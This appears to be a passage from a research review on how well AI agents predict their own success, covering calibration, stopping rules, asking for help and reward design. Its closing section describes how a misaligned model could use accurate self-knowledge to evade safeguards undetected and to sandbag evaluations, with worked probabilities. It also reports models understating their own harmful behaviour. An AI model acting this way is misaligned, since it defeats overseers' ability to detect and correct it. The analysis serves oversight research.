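Kaddour and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for code, in which people review patches that get a low estimate and the system accepts the rest. In their results, 72% of the estimates that models gave for failed patches in an ordinary review were at least 0.7, so a system with a cutoff of 0.7 would accept most failed patches. Telling the reviewing model to look for bugs reduced this share to 45%, at about twice the cost.

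Checking whether several models agree may not help either. When three models estimated success in advance, all three predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, and they were right about only 13% of those. The models tended to be overconfident about the same tasks, so their agreement was not an independent check.

### Deciding when to stop

Barkan and colleagues used their multi-step experiment to test whether an agent's estimates become more useful as it works and learns more about the task. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

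Only four of the ten models were clearly better at separating successes from failures after finishing than after the first step. The Sonnet models improved at first, because their confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve. But their confidence kept rising slowly on the problems they would fail, and their AUROC dropped below its starting value. A rule for stopping the agent would have worked better early in the task than late.

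Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite trend in average confidence when a separate agent, built on the same model, read the record of the work so far:

| Model | Actual success | Average estimate at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through | AUROC at the same points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67%, 63%, 47% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87%, 80%, 67% | 0.49, 0.64, 0.64 |
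| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58%, 37%, 17% | 0.62, 0.52, 0.52 |

GPT-5.2-Codex's and Claude Opus 4.5's estimates fell on tasks they solved as well as tasks they failed, so falling estimates don't necessarily show that the agents noticed they were in trouble. Claude's estimates fell slightly more on the tasks it solved. Stopping it whenever its confidence dropped sharply would therefore have ended good attempts along with bad ones.

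The two studies used different models and tasks, and reading a record of the work may encourage more doubt than doing it. Either way, an overseer needs to test a stopping rule at the point where it will apply.

The overseer should also compare how well stated confidence and step count predict success. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* made this comparison for a small model doing simulated household tasks. In two sets of results, step count had AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.68 for predicting which attempts at the same task would succeed, while stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.65 in both.

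### Asking for help

An agent capable of doing a task can still fail because it lacks information that only a person can provide. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five necessary details in each of 300 programming and database tasks. For example, a question might include the phrase "quick pit stops" without specifying how quick. The agents could ask a simulated person for the missing details.

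Given all the details, four frontier models solved 67% to 91% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to notice missing details and ask for them, they solved 1% to 39%. The GPT models asked about few of the missing details. On the programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked many questions, but only 26% of its questions were about a missing detail.

The benchmark exaggerates the effect of missing a single gap, because an agent must resolve every gap to pass. An agent with an 80% chance of finding each gap would find all of them in only about 43% of tasks. The shares of gaps found are more informative, and they were also low, at 14% to 61%.

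Asking an agent for its doubts before it starts would not solve the problem, because the agent cannot account for problems it has not yet discovered. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description.

Agents can also ask too often. Trinh and colleagues therefore combine precision, the share of questions that concern a real gap, with recall, the share of gaps that the agent asks about:

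Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but an Ask-F1 of about 15%. Training a 32-billion-parameter model to raise a version of this score made it ask better questions and solve more tasks. The gains carried over between programming and database tasks, so the model probably learned more than cues specific to one kind of task.

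The same tension arises when something in the agent's environment breaks. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) distinguishes two failures in coding agents. Some keep making useless calls after they have enough evidence to stop, while others hand over a problem they could still have fixed. An overseer who measures only the first failure may train agents to give up too soon.

### Choosing a model and trusting its forecast

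If one model is much stronger than the others, choosing among them doesn't require self-assessments. In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026), language models correctly predicted 77% to 80% of the time, before seeing any results, which of two named AI systems would do better on a benchmark. Self-specific knowledge becomes useful when two models have similar overall ability but succeed on different tasks. The models Yang and colleagues trained showed some of this knowledge when deciding what to delegate.

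An evaluator may also want to know how a model would behave in situations that are too expensive or dangerous to test. *Strangers to Themselves* used self-specific controls to show that models mostly describe AI systems in general, but it also suggests better ways to predict a model's behavior than asking how often it would do something. When models chose which of two situations would produce more of a behavior, their answers correlated with their actual behavior at 0.22, compared with 0.04 when they stated a rate.

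Given the same record of past behavior, Claude Sonnet 4 also predicted the other models' behavior better than they predicted their own, with a correlation of 0.28 compared with 0.19.

Self-reports can also make a model look safer than it is, which is the error that matters most to an evaluator. When models had only a description to work from, their estimates of how often they behaved in harmful ways were too low by an average of 19 percentage points, and by 42 points on one test. A low reported rate is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe.

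### How the artifact misleads an overseer

In the earlier example with 20 questions per programming language, the lowest-scoring quarter of languages averaged 52%. Suppose an overseer requires the model to follow a stricter procedure in those languages and then tests it again with new questions. This time it averages 61%.

The procedure may have done nothing. The model's true accuracy in those languages was 61% all along, and bad luck had lowered the first scores. If the model forecast 61% both times, its apparent overconfidence also fell from 9 points to zero. Mistaking luck for a real effect can make a harmless decision look bad too. An overseer who relaxes the rules in the highest-scoring quarter will see accuracy fall from 88% to 79%, even if the change had no effect.

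The overseer can test whether the procedure works by applying it to a random half of the low-scoring languages and comparing the two halves on new questions. If every language needs the procedure for safety, the overseer can run a second test before introducing the procedure and use those scores as the baseline.

Overconfidence can also shrink simply because a model becomes more accurate. If a model always states 90% confidence and its accuracy rises from 50% to 85%, its overconfidence drops from 40 points to 5, but its stated confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On harder tasks, where it succeeds half the time, the 40-point gap returns.

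The smaller calibration errors of the stronger models on Scale Labs' leaderboard could arise in the same way.

An overseer can check whether a model's self-knowledge has grown by comparing the old and new versions' AUROCs on tasks matched for success rate. The overseer can also report average confidence and accuracy separately to show which of them changed.

### New kinds of work and training that rewards guessing

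An overseer can correct inflated estimates by learning what success rate usually goes with each estimate. Kaddour and colleagues did this for GPT-5.2-Codex by fitting a curve from its estimates to its results, which reduced its calibration error to 1 point. With only 100 tasks, an error that small probably means they fitted and tested the curve on the same tasks. The correction left the AUROC at 0.58, so the estimates remained poor at identifying failures.

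Such a correction may also stop working when the tasks change. An estimate of 0.80 that corresponds to a success rate of 0.60 in web development might correspond to 0.30 in scientific computing. Discrimination can change too. In Cacioli's study, Gemma-2's confidence removed 28% of the uncertainty about whether its answers were right on popular culture questions, but only 8% on science and technology questions. A review cutoff that worked well on the first subject would miss many more errors on the second.

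Training can make estimates worse by rewarding guesses. If a benchmark gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", L and the threshold are both zero, so a model should always guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that this is one reason models confidently state falsehoods. An earlier version, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

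The earlier version proposes telling models to answer only if their confidence is above a target t, and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The penalty formula is the decision rule with G = 1, solved for the penalty. For a target of 75%, the paper lists a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3. The instructions have to state the target, because a model can't choose the right threshold without information about the penalty.

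Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the training reward instead. They report that rewarding only correct answers often worsens calibration and leads to more false answers on other kinds of problems. Their method adds a Brier score:

reward = c − (f − c)²

As before, c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and f is the stated confidence. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, it earns an average of 0.20 under the new reward when it states 100% confidence and 0.36 when it states 60%. Under the ordinary reward, it would earn an average of 0.60 whatever confidence it stated. The new reward improved both accuracy and calibration.

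Good incentives do not guarantee accurate self-assessments. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a reward that makes answering worthwhile only above a requested level of confidence, but notes that a model may still misjudge its chance of being right. All these methods also assume that a model's reports are sincere, and an overseer should not rely on that assumption when the model could benefit from a false report.

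### Safety benefits and risks

A model that can predict its own failures can request help, decline a dangerous task or warn a reviewer before an error causes harm. The same ability would help someone misuse the model. Barkan and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack, where a failed action can alert the defenders. An agent that attempts only the steps it is likely to complete would be harder to catch.

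A misaligned model could use the decision rule in the same way, counting getting caught as the loss. Suppose it makes five independent attempts to get around a safeguard, and overseers detect every failure. If it overestimates its ability and succeeds 60% of the time, it has only an 8% chance of avoiding detection. If it waits for opportunities with a 95% chance of success, its chance of avoiding detection rises to 77%, and overseers have fewer failed attempts to learn from.

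Self-knowledge also matters for sandbagging, which means deliberately scoring below one's true ability on a test. Suppose a model wants to score 40% on a test of 100 questions. It believes it can solve 80 of them but can solve only 60. If it tries on 40 of the 80 and deliberately fails the rest, it will get only about 30 right. Barkan and colleagues think current models would miss their targets by enough for evaluators to notice.

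They conclude that poor self-knowledge currently limits several of these risks, but warn that calibration could improve quickly. Their evidence comes from ordinary coding tasks and models released by late 2025, and they have not tested whether models can predict their success at evading a monitor. In their contract experiment, several models made better decisions after only a few failures, which is some reason for concern. Such learning would help an agent defer to people at work, but could also help a misaligned agent avoid detection.

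Overseers can get some of the benefits of accurate self-assessments without making models better at judging themselves. They can choose what to review using past success rates, other models' results or a separate forecaster whose predictions are kept from the working model. These methods don't rely on the model reporting honestly. They are less useful when a detail is missing partway through a task, because the agent may be the only one able to notice. Training agents to ask for help in those cases could also teach them to recognize when a harmful action is likely to fail.
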